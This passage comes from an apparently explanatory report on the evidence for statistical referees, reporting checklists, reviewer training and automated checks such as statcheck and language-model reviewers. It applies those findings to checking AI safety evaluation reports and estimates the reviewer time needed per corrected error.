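The two groups without a statistical referee gained 4.5 and 4.7 points, and the two groups with one gained 9.1 and 11.3. Overall, having a referee added 5.5 points to the gain (published 95% interval 4.3 to 6.7), equivalent to one extra point on five or six of the 36 items. This effect is modest, and even with a referee the average item ended at only about 2.6 out of 5.

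Suggesting a guideline to reviewers added 0.9 points (−0.3 to 2.1). The journal only enclosed one guideline with its letter to the reviewers and named some others, and nobody asked the reviewers whether they had used any of them. The result therefore shows little about how much a guideline can help when reviewers apply it.

The third trial tested that. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011), Cobo, Cortés and colleagues randomly assigned 92 papers that had already passed ordinary review, 51 to an extra review and 41 to a control group. For the extra review, Cobo, a senior statistician, checked each paper against the relevant reporting guideline and listed what was missing. Four of the control papers also got the extra review by mistake.

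Each extra review contained 13.5 suggestions on average and took about 28 minutes of reading and 41 minutes of writing. In one sample review, the statistician asked for 95% confidence intervals, and for exact binomial methods if the normal approximation didn't apply. The statistician also asked why the authors had chosen their sample size, and which of the many relationships they studied had been hypotheses from the start. Nearly the same requests would apply to the invented report, which has no intervals, doesn't justify using 200 items, and compares ten categories without naming a main one.

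Overall quality improved in 43% of the papers assigned the extra review (22 of 51) and 20% of the control papers (8 of 41). But the main outcome, chosen in advance, was the average change in overall quality on a five-point scale. The extra review raised it by 0.25 points, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.54. The trial is inconclusive because that interval includes both zero and 0.40, the effect the researchers had planned the trial to detect. They describe the effect as "smaller than hypothesised and not definitively demonstrated".

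A reader who saw only the jump from 20% to 43% would get a more favorable picture. The paper reports three measures of quality: the overall score, the average over the items, and the share of papers that improved. Each measure is analysed twice, first by the group each paper was randomly assigned to and then by the reviews each paper actually received. The second analysis moves the four control papers that got the extra review by mistake into the extra-review group. Four of the six results are statistically significant, but the main one is not.

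Authors also followed the statistician's suggestions less closely than the ordinary reviewers' suggestions. Raters gave their compliance average scores of 2.70 and 3.08, respectively, on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that authors may have learned of the guidelines too late. The developer in the invented report could add a confidence interval in minutes, but adding templates or training a second model would mean redoing part of the study.

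### How large the effect was in the 2007 trial

The published interval for the 5.5-point effect looks too narrow for the other numbers in the paper. Cobo and colleagues give 6.4 points as the standard deviation of the improvement in scores. There were 55 papers with a statistical referee and 60 without, so the standard error of the difference should be

6.4 × √(1/55 + 1/60) = 1.2 points

A 95% interval would extend about 2.3 points on either side of the estimate, from 3.2 to 7.8. The published interval extends only 1.2 points on either side, which is one standard error.

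The size of the effect in standard deviations depends on which standard deviation the analyst uses.

| Standard deviation | Size | Effect of a statistical referee |
|---|---|---|
| Of the improvement, as implied by the published interval | 3.3 points | 1.7 |
| Of the improvement, as stated in the paper | 6.4 points | 0.86 |
| Of the papers' initial scores | 19.1 points | 0.29 |

An effect of 1.7 would be very large. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined the first two trials and got 0.58, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.98. Different scales can't explain why this is lower than 1.7, because both trials used versions of the same scale and the combined result is in standard deviations anyway.

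The choice of groups explains some of it. Bruce and colleagues wanted the effect of a statistical referee alone, so they left out the two groups that involved a guideline. That left 62 papers from the 2007 trial, in which the referee added about 4.5 points instead of 5.5. They then averaged this result with the result from the first trial's 43 papers, where the effect was roughly 0.45 standard deviations, judging by the interval.

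Dividing the 4.5 points by a standard deviation of 6.4 gives 0.7, and the average of the two trials, weighted by size, is then about 0.6, very close to the published 0.58. Dividing by 3.3 instead gives 1.4, and the average is about 1.0. The choice of groups therefore explains the gap between 0.58 and 0.86, but not the gap between 0.58 and 1.7.

Another result in the 2007 paper fits the larger standard deviation. When the researchers repeated the analysis separately for papers that the raters had guessed were in one group or the other, the effect was 5.9 points, with an interval of 3.4 to 8.5, or about 2.6 points either side.

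The published interval could still be correct. Adjusting for other differences between papers could have narrowed it, although the adjustment would have had to explain almost three-quarters of the variance in improvement, and the paper describes a main analysis with only the two interventions. The interval may instead show one standard error under the wrong label. Or the software may have reported half of each effect, as some programs do for this kind of design, and somebody doubled the estimates without doubling the intervals. Finding out which explanation is right would require the original data.

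The main finding holds with either standard error, because 5.5 points is more than four times the larger one. But with the larger error, the interval for the guideline result would run from about −1.4 to 3.2 points, so the trial can't rule out that suggesting a guideline helped more than half as much as adding a statistical referee.

### One journal and one extra reviewer

All three trials took place at the same journal, *Medicina Clínica*, so they form a single cluster for estimating how well statistical refereeing works elsewhere. More papers from that journal would not show how much the effect varies between journals. Its impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles, was only 1.4 at the time of the third trial. Leading journals may have papers with fewer faults to correct, but they may also attract better referees.

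The number of referees matters for the same reason. The 2007 trial used 39, about half with technical degrees, mostly in statistics, and half with degrees in medicine, biology or psychology. In the 2011 trial, one statistician wrote every extra review, so the trial tested only that statistician, much as the invented report tests only one trained model. Another statistician might have had more or less effect, and adding papers to the trial would not show how much the effect varies between statisticians.

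Neither the 2007 nor the 2011 trial shows that the gain came from statistical knowledge. The papers in the treatment groups had an additional reviewer, and a third clinician might also have improved them. Cobo and colleagues acknowledge this. A control group with an extra clinical reviewer would have separated the two explanations.

### Missing papers and raters who could guess

The first trial randomised 82 papers but analysed only 43, according to Bruce and colleagues. Their table therefore rates the risk of bias from missing data as high, although their text calls the trial's risk of bias low. If authors who received harder reviews took longer to revise, the papers that arrived in time would be an unrepresentative sample.

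The 2007 trial lost 14 of its 129 papers because their authors missed the deadline. Nine came from the groups without a statistical referee and five from the groups with one. Even if the five had not improved at all, the nine would have had to improve by about 40 points each to cancel the effect, and papers in their groups typically improved by fewer than 5. The missing papers are therefore not a plausible explanation for the result.

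A bigger concern is that the raters, who were not supposed to know which papers had received the extra review, may have been able to tell. In the 2011 trial, they guessed the group correctly for 62% of papers (56 of 90, interval 51% to 72%). In the 2007 trial, they guessed correctly whether a statistician had been involved for 60.8% of the papers on which they made a guess (interval 49.1% to 71.6%). A rater who believes in statistical refereeing might give higher scores to papers that seem to have had it.

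Raters could guess correctly without being biased, because they guessed from the changes they saw, and if statistical referees improve the statistics, guessing should be easier. It is reassuring that the effect in the 2007 trial did not shrink when the results were analyzed separately by guess. But the raters were members of the research team. Cobo was one of the two in 2007, and in 2011 three junior statisticians who co-wrote the paper rated the results of Cobo's own reviews. Before discussing their scores, the three agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. Raters from outside the team would have made the results more convincing.

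### The 36 items

Cobo and colleagues tested whether statistical referees improved each of the 36 items and found a significant effect on ten. They did not correct for the number of tests. If the referees had made no difference to any item, about two would have been significant by chance, so most of the ten effects are probably real.

The four items with the largest gains were quantitative methods (0.50 points), clear reporting (0.49), study design (0.41) and the reporting of multiple measures (0.38). A Bonferroni correction for 36 tests requires a p-value below about 0.0014. Judging by the published intervals, the first three gains meet that threshold, but the fourth, with a p-value of about 0.005, does not.

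The item on confidence intervals was not among the ten, although the papers initially averaged only 1.9 out of 5 on it. This is disappointing because a missing interval is one of the easiest faults to notice and correct. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest gain on a single item.

Of the 36 tests of the guideline's effects, four were statistically significant, two positive and two negative. A result like this would not be surprising if the guideline had no real effects.

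### Better reports of the same research

The scale used in all three trials measures how well a paper describes the research. The 2011 paper points out that the scale does not measure the quality of the research itself, so a paper can gain points even if its conclusion is still wrong. If the developer in the invented report explained clearly that it had treated 200 items from 20 templates as independent, the report would score higher on its description of methods, but its p-value would still be too small.

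The overlap between the scale and the reporting guidelines makes this worse. In the 2011 trial, 28 of the 36 specific items on the scale matched items in the guidelines, and the statistician asked authors to supply those items, which is a little like training a model on the test. The main outcome was a separate judgement of overall quality, but the same raters made it with the same list in front of them.

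No trial has counted how many wrong results statistical referees prevented. That would require reanalysing each paper's data before and after review, or planting known errors in papers and checking which ones the referees found. Gardner and Bond came closest by assessing whether each paper was statistically acceptable, but they had no control group.

### Citations as an outcome

Citation counts don't depend on raters, who might guess which group an article was in. In *Adherence to reporting guidelines increases the number of citations* (2019), Vilaró, Cortés and colleagues counted how often other papers had cited the articles from the last two trials by the end of 2016. They estimated that using both a statistical reviewer and a reporting guideline raised citations by 43%, with an interval of 3% to 98%.

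The researchers chose this outcome years after the trials and call the analysis exploratory. About 86% of the weight comes from the 2011 trial, so the result is close to a reanalysis of that one trial. In it, the articles assigned the extra review averaged 5.1 citations and the control articles 3.6. The median was three in both groups, so the gain came from a minority of well-cited articles. The share of uncited articles was higher in the extra-review group, at 7 of 51 compared with 2 of 41.

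The 2007 trial gives even less support for statistical referees as such. Vilaró and colleagues left the group with only a statistical referee out of their main analysis, to match the design of the later trial. That group's articles averaged 8.4 citations, the same as the control group's. The articles whose reviewers had received only a guideline averaged 10.3, but one article with 89 citations adds about 4 to that average. Citations also depend on topic and luck, and researchers sometimes cite a paper because it is wrong.

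### What editors and authors think

Editors are more enthusiastic about statistical review than the trials justify. Hardwicke and Goodman (2020), in *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts*, surveyed 364 leading journals in 2017 and received 107 usable responses. Of the 71 journals that sent more than a tenth of their papers to a statistician, editors at 73% said this led to an important change at least half the time. Most also valued statistical referees for improving how papers interpret results and discuss limitations, as well as for checking the calculations.

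Yet only 23% of the 107 journals used a statistical referee for every research article, and 34% used one for a tenth of their articles or fewer. In a similar survey in 1998, 33% used one for every article. This drop could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10), but the surveys show no sign of growth over two decades of increasing concern about unreliable research. The true share is probably lower than 23%, because the survey covered prominent journals, and journals that use statisticians may have been more likely to respond.

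Among the 36 journals that rarely used statistical referees, nine said they lacked the resources or couldn't find any. Another 14 said their articles didn't need them, and eight said that ordinary reviewers or editors already covered the statistics. Altman's account of who usually reviews medical papers gives reason to doubt that last answer.

In *Authors' Assessment of the Impact and Value of Statistical Review*, Stack, Ludwig and colleagues surveyed people whose articles the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published from 2012 to 2016 after statistical review. Of the 337 who answered, 57% said the review improved their article moderately or greatly, and 58% said it took considerable effort. About 54% thought the effort was worth it, and 10% thought it was not. The survey left out authors whose papers the journal had rejected, who might have rated the review less favorably.

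More than half of the authors saw improvements in the methods and results sections, but only 32% saw any in the conclusions. The weakest part of the invented report is its conclusion, which attributes a difference between two models to a training method, so a referee who improved only the other sections would leave the report's most important error in place.

### Errors that referees flagged and journals published anyway

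A journal may publish an error even after a referee has found it. In Gardner and Bond's study, seven of the 45 papers were still unacceptable when the *BMJ* published them. According to Altman, the statistical referee had criticised four of the seven, and the authors had not dealt with the criticisms adequately.

A 2002 study by Schriger and colleagues found the same problem at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. In 1997, the journal had arranged for one of two specialists in methods and statistics to review every original research article. As Hardwicke and Goodman recount, the statistical quality of articles improved measurably, but many of the errors the specialists had flagged still appeared in print. Some authors said they had fixed a problem when they hadn't, and others ignored the comment or argued against it. Some comments never reached the authors. In each case, the editor in charge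 failed to follow up, and the journal later changed its procedures.

Following up is harder when reviewers disagree. In *The use of dedicated methodology and statistical reviewers for peer review*, Day, Schriger and colleagues (2002) classified the comments in 125 reviews written by the journal's two specialists and 68 written by its ordinary reviewers. The ordinary reviewers paid much less attention to methods, and 45% of their comments had nothing to do with methods or statistics. When both kinds of reviewer commented on methods, they often contradicted each other. Authors who receive contradictory advice can follow whichever is easier, unless an editor who understands the issue decides which is right.

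The simplest safeguard is to show the referee the revised paper. In Hardwicke and Goodman's survey, 72% of the 71 journals that regularly used statistical referees always or usually did this. If a referee had asked the invented report's developer to account for shared templates, the referee could then check whether the p-value had changed from 0.013 to about 0.10, or whether the developer had only added a sentence about templates to the limitations.

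Journals can also refuse to publish until the author makes the correction. Hardwicke and Goodman consider this power essential and doubt that comments after publication can replace it. A developer that publishes its own system card has no outside editor with that power, so it can commission an excellent statistical review and then release the card and the model without making any of the corrections.

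## What checklists, reviewer training and automated checks achieve

Statisticians are scarce, so journals have also tried to catch errors by training their existing reviewers, handing out checklists and running software on manuscripts. Trials of some of these methods have been much larger than trials of statistical referees, and many of the results are disappointing.

### Training reviewers to find planted errors

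The largest trial of reviewer training took place at the *BMJ*. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, disguised three published reports of randomised trials and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. They randomly assigned 609 reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. The reviewers assessed the first paper before the training, the second paper two to three months after it, and the third about six months later.

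Most reviewers missed most of the errors. In a later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. If every error were equally easy to find, three independent reviewers would together find about 64% of those in the first paper. Some errors are harder to find than others, so a real panel would find fewer. Reviewers found biased randomisation most often. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest.

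These figures may understate reviewers' ability to find errors, because some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had enough reasons to reject the paper. This would have affected all three groups, so it matters less for comparing them.

| Major errors found, out of nine | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

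Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper. The gap was smaller for the third paper and not significant after the researchers adjusted for first-paper scores and multiple comparisons, though that doesn't prove the benefit had disappeared. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a Cochrane review of ten trials, gives averages of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without, which seem to come from the third paper. Cochrane has little confidence in the difference of 0.55 errors (95% interval 0.20 to 0.90). One reason for caution is that many reviewers dropped out, and those who left after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed.

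Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper, the right decision for a paper this bad. But the quality of their reviews rose by at most 0.29 points on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4 the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. About four in five trainees had expected their reviews to improve.

Bruce and colleagues also found no clear benefit when they combined this trial with four comparisons at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which tested written feedback, mentoring and a workshop. Some of those comparisons were very weak, including one that randomised 150 reviewers and analysed only 22.

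The *BMJ* training taught reviewers how to appraise randomised trials in general. Teaching them to look for one specific error, such as treating variants of a template as independent items, might work better, but these trials of reviewer training didn't test that.

### Suggesting, requiring and verifying a checklist

A journal can recommend a checklist, require authors to submit a completed one, or have someone check the manuscript against it. The trials suggest that this choice matters more than the checklist itself.

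Suggesting a guideline to reviewers had little effect at *Medicina Clínica*, and two larger trials had similar results. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes both trials. Reviewers received an email explaining ten important items that authors often report badly, with instructions to ask authors for anything missing. One trial covered reports of randomised trials at seven journals, and the other covered trial protocols at *BMJ Open*. Neither trial showed a clear improvement in the published articles.

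Suggestions to authors haven't worked much better. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* tested an online version of CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, at journals that endorsed the guideline but didn't require a completed checklist. *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) reports that this trial involved 46 journals and found no benefit. Struthers and colleagues tried to reach authors earlier, with a writing template that included the guideline's items. They randomised 130 authors, but only 37 sent back a manuscript, so the trial was too small to settle whether the template helped.

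Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomised 1,689 manuscripts on animal research at *PLOS ONE* to test a checklist requirement. In one group, the journal told authors to submit a completed checklist showing the page where they had reported each item. Nobody checked the answers against the manuscript, and a paper could still go forward if its authors ignored two requests for the checklist. None of the accepted papers in either group reported all 38 items. The share of papers reporting how the animals were kept rose from 52.1% to 74.1%, the only significant improvement on any item. The researchers had planned the trial to detect increases of about 20 percentage points, so it could have missed smaller gains on other items.

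A requirement may work better when authors are closer to publication. Hair and colleagues cite evidence that after ten *Nature* journals began requiring a checklist at the first revision, their reporting improved compared with similar journals, though the ten were not chosen at random.

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested verification with 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. For half of them, a doctoral student with a background in statistics checked eight core items from the guideline. The student wrote a specific request for each missing detail and included an example of good reporting. The editor sent these requests to the authors with the decision letter. The checks took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. After adjustment for initial scores, revised papers in this group adequately reported about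 1.4 more of the eight items than the other half.

Three of these studies measured the share of items that a paper reported adequately, so their results can go on the same scale.

| What the study tested | Papers analysed | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to reviewers, trial reports (Speich and colleagues) | 243 | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Reminder to reviewers, trial protocols (Speich and colleagues) | 178 | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
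| Writing template for authors (Struthers and colleagues) | 37 | 6.9 (−4.6 to 18.4) |
| Expert check with specific requests (Blanco and colleagues) | 24 | 18 (4 to 32) |

The evidence against reminders is fairly strong, because both intervals rule out a gain of one item in ten. The evidence for verification is thin. The expert check did about 15 points better than the first reminder trial, but that difference is borderline significant (p of about 0.05), and the trials used different journals and items. The extra review at *Medicina Clínica*, which also verified guideline items, had an inconclusive main result.

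Blanco and colleagues also had to score six manuscripts that the journal rejected and that never had a revised version. They gave each one eight minus its initial score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported paper is a success. A quarter of the scores therefore don't measure how well authors revised their papers.

The three approaches would also differ for the invented report if it had a chart with unlabelled error bars of one standard error. A reviewer with a reminder might or might not look at the bars. A required checklist would let the developer write "error bars: yes, page 12". Someone who checked page 12 would see that the bars had no label and could ask for 95% intervals.

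### A question about statistics on the review form

Some journals ask every reviewer to assess a paper's statistics. *Does peer review improve the statistical content of manuscripts?* (Garcia-Costa, Forte and colleagues, 2022) examined 27,467 submissions to four Royal Society journals from 2006 to 2017. Three of the journals had a question about statistics on their review form. The researchers counted the different statistical terms in each manuscript before and after review, and found that the question had no significant effect on the change in that count.

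The number of submissions makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Only 11,243 of the manuscripts had usable records of peer review, and the journals rejected about half of those after the first round. Only one journal, with 731 of the reviewed manuscripts, lacked the question, so any other difference between that journal and the rest could have hidden an effect of the question or produced a false one.

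The researchers also make clear that the study measured the amount of statistical content, not its correctness. Half of the accepted papers gained statistical terms during review and a quarter lost some, but we can't tell which ones improved. The terms counted included "confidence interval", "bias", "sample" and "significant". The count would stay the same if the developer in the invented report corrected a p-value from 0.013 to 0.10, and it could rise if the developer added the false statement that its sample had no bias.

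### How statcheck recomputes a p-value

Software can verify some results. Psychologists usually report a test with a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p-value. The first two determine the third, so a program can check whether they agree. The free program Statcheck does this for whole articles. According to *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*, it converts an article to plain text, searches for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, recomputes each p-value and compares it with the reported one, allowing for rounding.

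*Willingness to Share Research Data*, which used the same logic in a spreadsheet, gives the example "t(15) = 2.3; p = 0.034". A t statistic of exactly 2.3 with 15 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.036. But the 2.3 may be rounded from anything between 2.25 and 2.35, so the correct p-value could be between 0.033 and 0.040. The reported value is in that range and therefore passes.

Suppose a paper instead reported t(15) = 2.0 and p = 0.04. Even if the unrounded statistic were 2.05, the p-value would be 0.058. Statcheck would flag this as a gross error, because the reported p-value is below 0.05 and the recomputed one is above it.

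Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight major journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross error.

Statcheck misses many errors and raises some false alarms. The psychologist Thomas Schmidt, a critic of the program, reanalysed a validation study by its developers. In a 2017 postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), he reports that in 1,120 tests the program correctly flagged 29 errors, raised 19 false alarms and missed an estimated 27 errors. About 60% of its flags were correct, and it caught about 52% of the errors. It didn't recognise 435 of the tests. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024)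 adds that almost any departure from the expected format makes the program skip a result, and that it can rarely read results in tables.

*Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* lists one-tailed tests, misread characters and corrections for multiple testing as sources of false alarms. The checklist trial at *PLOS ONE* provides an example involving a correction for multiple testing. For the item on how the animals were kept, Hair and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 34.0 with one degree of freedom and a p-value of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. Recomputing the p-value from that statistic gives 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 38 times smaller. The published value is still correct, because the researchers tested 38 items and Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 38.

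The same abstract contains a real error that statcheck doesn't look for. It reports that the journal accepted 762 manuscripts, 340 in one group and 332 in the other, but those add up to 672. A table in Speich and colleagues' paper gives an estimate of 2.2 points with an interval from −6.5 to 2.3, while the text gives −2.3 to 6.5. Simple arithmetic checks would flag both errors.

Statcheck would find no errors in the invented report because the report contains no test statistics. It also can't detect a wrong choice of test. If the developer had compared the models with an unpaired test and reported z = 1.51 and p = 0.13, the two values would be consistent with each other, even though the developer should have used a paired test.

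### What happened when journals adopted statcheck

PsychOpen, a psychology publisher, runs statcheck on articles and asks authors to correct every inconsistency before publication. This goes further than a checklist because the publisher looks for errors and tells authors where they are.

*Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* both made the program statcheck part of peer review. In *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, Nuijten and Wicherts compared articles from before and after the change with articles from two similar journals that had not adopted statcheck, more than 7,000 articles in all. Inconsistent p-values became much less common at the journals that adopted it.

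The researchers call this a quasi-experiment because the two journals chose to use statcheck rather than being randomly assigned to it. Editors who care about reporting errors may have made other improvements around the same time. The comparison journals help rule out a field-wide trend, but not other changes at the two journals that adopted statcheck. The study includes thousands of articles, enough to estimate each journal's error rate precisely, but only four journals.

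The outcome also depended on results that software could extract from the articles, so an author could lower the error count by correcting a p-value or by writing it in a format the program can't read. A real effect is still plausible, because the journal points to a specific mistake that the author can usually fix in minutes.

### Error bars on a conference checklist

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to state in a checklist whether their paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors can answer no if they justify it, for example by explaining that error bars would take too much computing. Limited computing can be a good reason not to train several models with different seeds, but it is not a good reason to leave out a confidence interval across test items, which takes almost no computing.

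The checklist requires an answer but doesn't ensure that anyone verifies it, so the trial at *PLOS ONE* is a reason to doubt how much the checklist achieves. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers report uncertainty, but their sample combines several conferences and includes years before the checklist existed, so it can't show whether the checklist has helped.

### Language models as reviewers

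A language model can read parts of a paper that statcheck can't, including the study's design and conclusions. It can also flag errors in correct work, so its detection rate is of little use without its false alarm rate.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) cites two earlier studies of automated checking with very different results. In 2025, Son and colleagues tested models on scientific manuscripts whose errors were serious enough to need a published correction. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors. At most 6.1% of a model's flags were correct, so even the best model on this measure raised about 15 false alarms for each real error. Newer models probably do better. In 2026, Chelate and Heuer planted flaws in statistical analysis scripts. Model reviewers found nearly all of the flaws but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts.

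Dong's own study, from November 2026, measured both rates for scientific code, results and data. It used CrossAudit, a system in which one company's model checks work by another company's model, and ordinary programs check whatever they can. The checking model read each piece of code eight times and each report or data table four times, and one serious objection in any reading counted as a flag.

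| Material | Checker | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with the whole problem as the task | Model | 87.7% of 81 | 68.7% of 150 |
| Code, with one step as the task | Model | 72.8% of 81 | 36.0% of 150 |
| Reports that disagree with their own files | Program | 49 of 49 | 0 of 74 |
| Reports with the same error in every file | Program | 0 of 25 | 0 of 74 |
| Reports with the same error in every file | Model | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
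| Data tables | Program | 92 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
| Data tables | Model | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
| Data tables | Either | 112 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

The first two rows cover the same code. Each piece carried out one step of a larger problem, and the model sometimes objected that the code didn't solve the whole problem. Telling the model that the task was only that step nearly halved the false alarms, but the model also caught fewer of the faults.

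Whether a false-alarm rate of 36% is acceptable depends on how common faults are. If one piece of code in ten were faulty, about 18% of the flagged pieces would be faulty. If half were faulty, the figure would be 67%. With a single reading, the model flagged 61.7% of the faulty code and 19.8% of the correct code, so going from one reading to eight raised the false-alarm rate by more percentage points than it raised the detection rate.

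The program traced each number in the reports back to its source. It caught every mismatch, but it couldn't detect an error that appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The model found most of these errors by working out the value from the code. In one case, the report gave 1,000 and the model calculated 1. Two of the model's 23 correct flags were based on wrong calculations.

Dong also read the model's objections to the 12 supposedly sound reports. Eight of the objections were correct, because Dong had introduced mistakes while preparing the material. Anyone who measures a reviewer's false alarms should therefore check the supposedly sound examples for errors.

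In the data tables, the model was good at noticing values that made no physical sense, such as an average atomic radius that was far too small because someone had changed the unit. But it flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 with shuffled values in one column. A reader can find these faults only by comparing many rows. A model might miss shared templates in a file of 200 test items for the same reason, but a program can count template labels or search for similar prompts.

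Dong preregistered the studies, but the faults in the reports and data tables were planted, the files were small, and no human rated any of the model's findings. None of the material was a safety evaluation.

A reviewer needs the underlying files to find many of these errors. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two model judges on 50 research attempts by AI agents. One judge read only the transcript, in a single pass, and found 63.5% of the failures that human experts had identified. The other could open the code, logs and data and run programs, and it found 80.7%. Of the second judge's flags, 85.4% were correct, compared with 70.2% of the first's. Access to the files probably explains part of the gain, but the second judge also had a detailed rubric and an automatic check on its work. The experts had used the same 50 attempts to refine their list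 of failures, so both judges might do worse on new attempts.

Specific instructions seem to affect models more than reminders affect human reviewers. Another part of Dong's study, on general programming problems, added one sentence telling the model to look for what the visible tests did not cover. With that sentence, the model flagged 30.9 percentage points more of the faulty programs, but also 20.7 points more of the correct ones.

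More objections don't necessarily lead to better work. Dong had another model revise some of the programs in response to the objections. After one revision, the share that passed a hidden set of tests was 5.4 percentage points higher with the added sentence (95% interval −0.9 to 12.1), so the extra objections may not have helped.

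## Choose the cheapest review that catches each error

A safety report can contain all five errors, and a reviewer rarely has time to look for each of them thoroughly. One way to compare checks is by how much they cost for each error they remove:

cost per error corrected = cost of the review / (P₁ × P₂ × P₃)

P₁ is the chance that the report contains the error, P₂ is the chance that the reviewer finds it if it is there, and P₃ is the chance that the authors fix it if the reviewer finds it.

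By this measure, missing confidence intervals take very little reviewer time to correct. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 84% did not use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose safety reports are similar, the reviewer needs 5 minutes to recompute the main interval, and nine in ten authors add it when asked. The reviewer then spends 5 / (0.84 × 1 × 0.9), or about 7 minutes, per correction.

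Catching shared templates takes far more reviewer time by reading the report than by checking a results file that labels each item's template. Suppose half of all reports ignore shared templates, a statistician who spends an hour on a report notices 70% of the time, and authors then redo the analysis in half of those cases. Each correction takes 60 / (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5) minutes of the statistician's time, or 5.7 hours. If the developer supplies the labeled file, a reviewer who spends 5 minutes on each report might catch the error 95% of the time, and each correction would take 21 minutes.

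Following up can also reduce the review time needed for each corrected report. Suppose the statistician spends another 15 minutes on the revised version of each report with a flagged error, and this raises the share of authors who fix it from 50% to 90%. The time per corrected report falls from 5.7 hours to about 3.5, although the average review takes 5 minutes longer. Apart from the 84%, the inputs are all assumptions, and reviewers with better estimates should use those instead.

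The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. Six hours of review is a lot for a minor result, but not if a developer is about to release a model because of it. The formula also leaves out false alarms. A model reviewer that flags a third of sound work, as one did in Dong's study of code, is cheap to run but can take up a lot of the authors' time.

### What one improved paper cost in the 2011 trial

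In the 2011 trial at *Medicina Clínica*, each extra review by a statistician took about 69 minutes, and Cobo and colleagues report that it took 4.2 reviews to produce one additional improved paper. That works out to about 4.8 hours of a statistician's time. The 95% interval for the 4.2 runs from 2.3 to 31.2, so the time could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 36 hours.

Even that range may be optimistic, because the share of papers that improved was a secondary outcome and the main outcome was inconclusive. The extra review may have made no difference, in which case no amount of the statistician's time would have produced an additional improved paper.

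A journal can also save the statistician's time by waiting for the ordinary reviews before requesting a statistical one. The statistician in the study reviewed all 126 papers, including 34 that the editors rejected because of the ordinary reviews. If those 34 took as long as the rest, the time required rises to about 6.6 hours.

These figures don't apply to safety evaluations. The trial counted a paper as improved if its overall score rose on a five-point scale, which can happen even if a particular error remains. It also tested only one statistician, at one journal, who worked from the text alone. A referee for a safety report would need the item results, and a system card can describe dozens of evaluations. A developer can also publish without the editorial approval that authors at *Medicina Clínica* needed.

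The trial still gives a rough idea of how much time review takes. A person who reads a paper and comments on it probably spends hours rather than minutes for each improvement. The small trial of expert checks at *BMJ Open* found a similar figure, about an hour of checking for each additional item reported adequately.

### The cheapest check for each error

The times in this table are rough estimates for one headline comparison, and no study has measured them. They apply when the reviewer already has the material in the second column.

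| Error | What the reviewer must see | Cheapest check | Estimated time | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid confidence interval | Number of failures and attempts | Recompute the Wilson interval | 5 minutes | Grader errors, unrepresentative items |
| Too few independent items | Result and template label for every item | Rerun the comparison, paired and clustered | 15 minutes | Different templates that resemble one another |
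| Uncorrected multiple comparisons | Every comparison and variant the authors tried, or a dated plan | Apply Holm's method to the full list | 15 minutes | Anything the authors leave off the list |
| Only one training seed | Number of training runs and the result of each | Compare the claim with the number of runs | 5 minutes | How much the method's results vary |
| Contamination | When the items became public, when all training ended, what the data contained | Compare the dates | 15 minutes | New items made from old material, recognition of the test |

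A 5-minute check can expose an error that would take months to fix. A reviewer can easily see that the developer of model B trained only one model by the new method, but few developers will train several more because a reviewer asked, and they are much more likely to change a sentence. A reviewer should therefore offer authors a choice between new evidence and a narrower claim, which raises P₃ without adding work for the reviewer.

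Contamination is similar, because comparing the dates takes minutes but writing a fresh test could take weeks.

### Recompute the results from a file

Free software can do most of the recomputation. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that reads a table of scores with one row per item and model. The library calculates Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, runs McNemar's test and other paired comparisons, and applies Holm's method or Benjamini-Hochberg to every pair of models in the file. It can also read the output of lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, two widely used programs for running evaluations, so many developers would not need to reformat their results.

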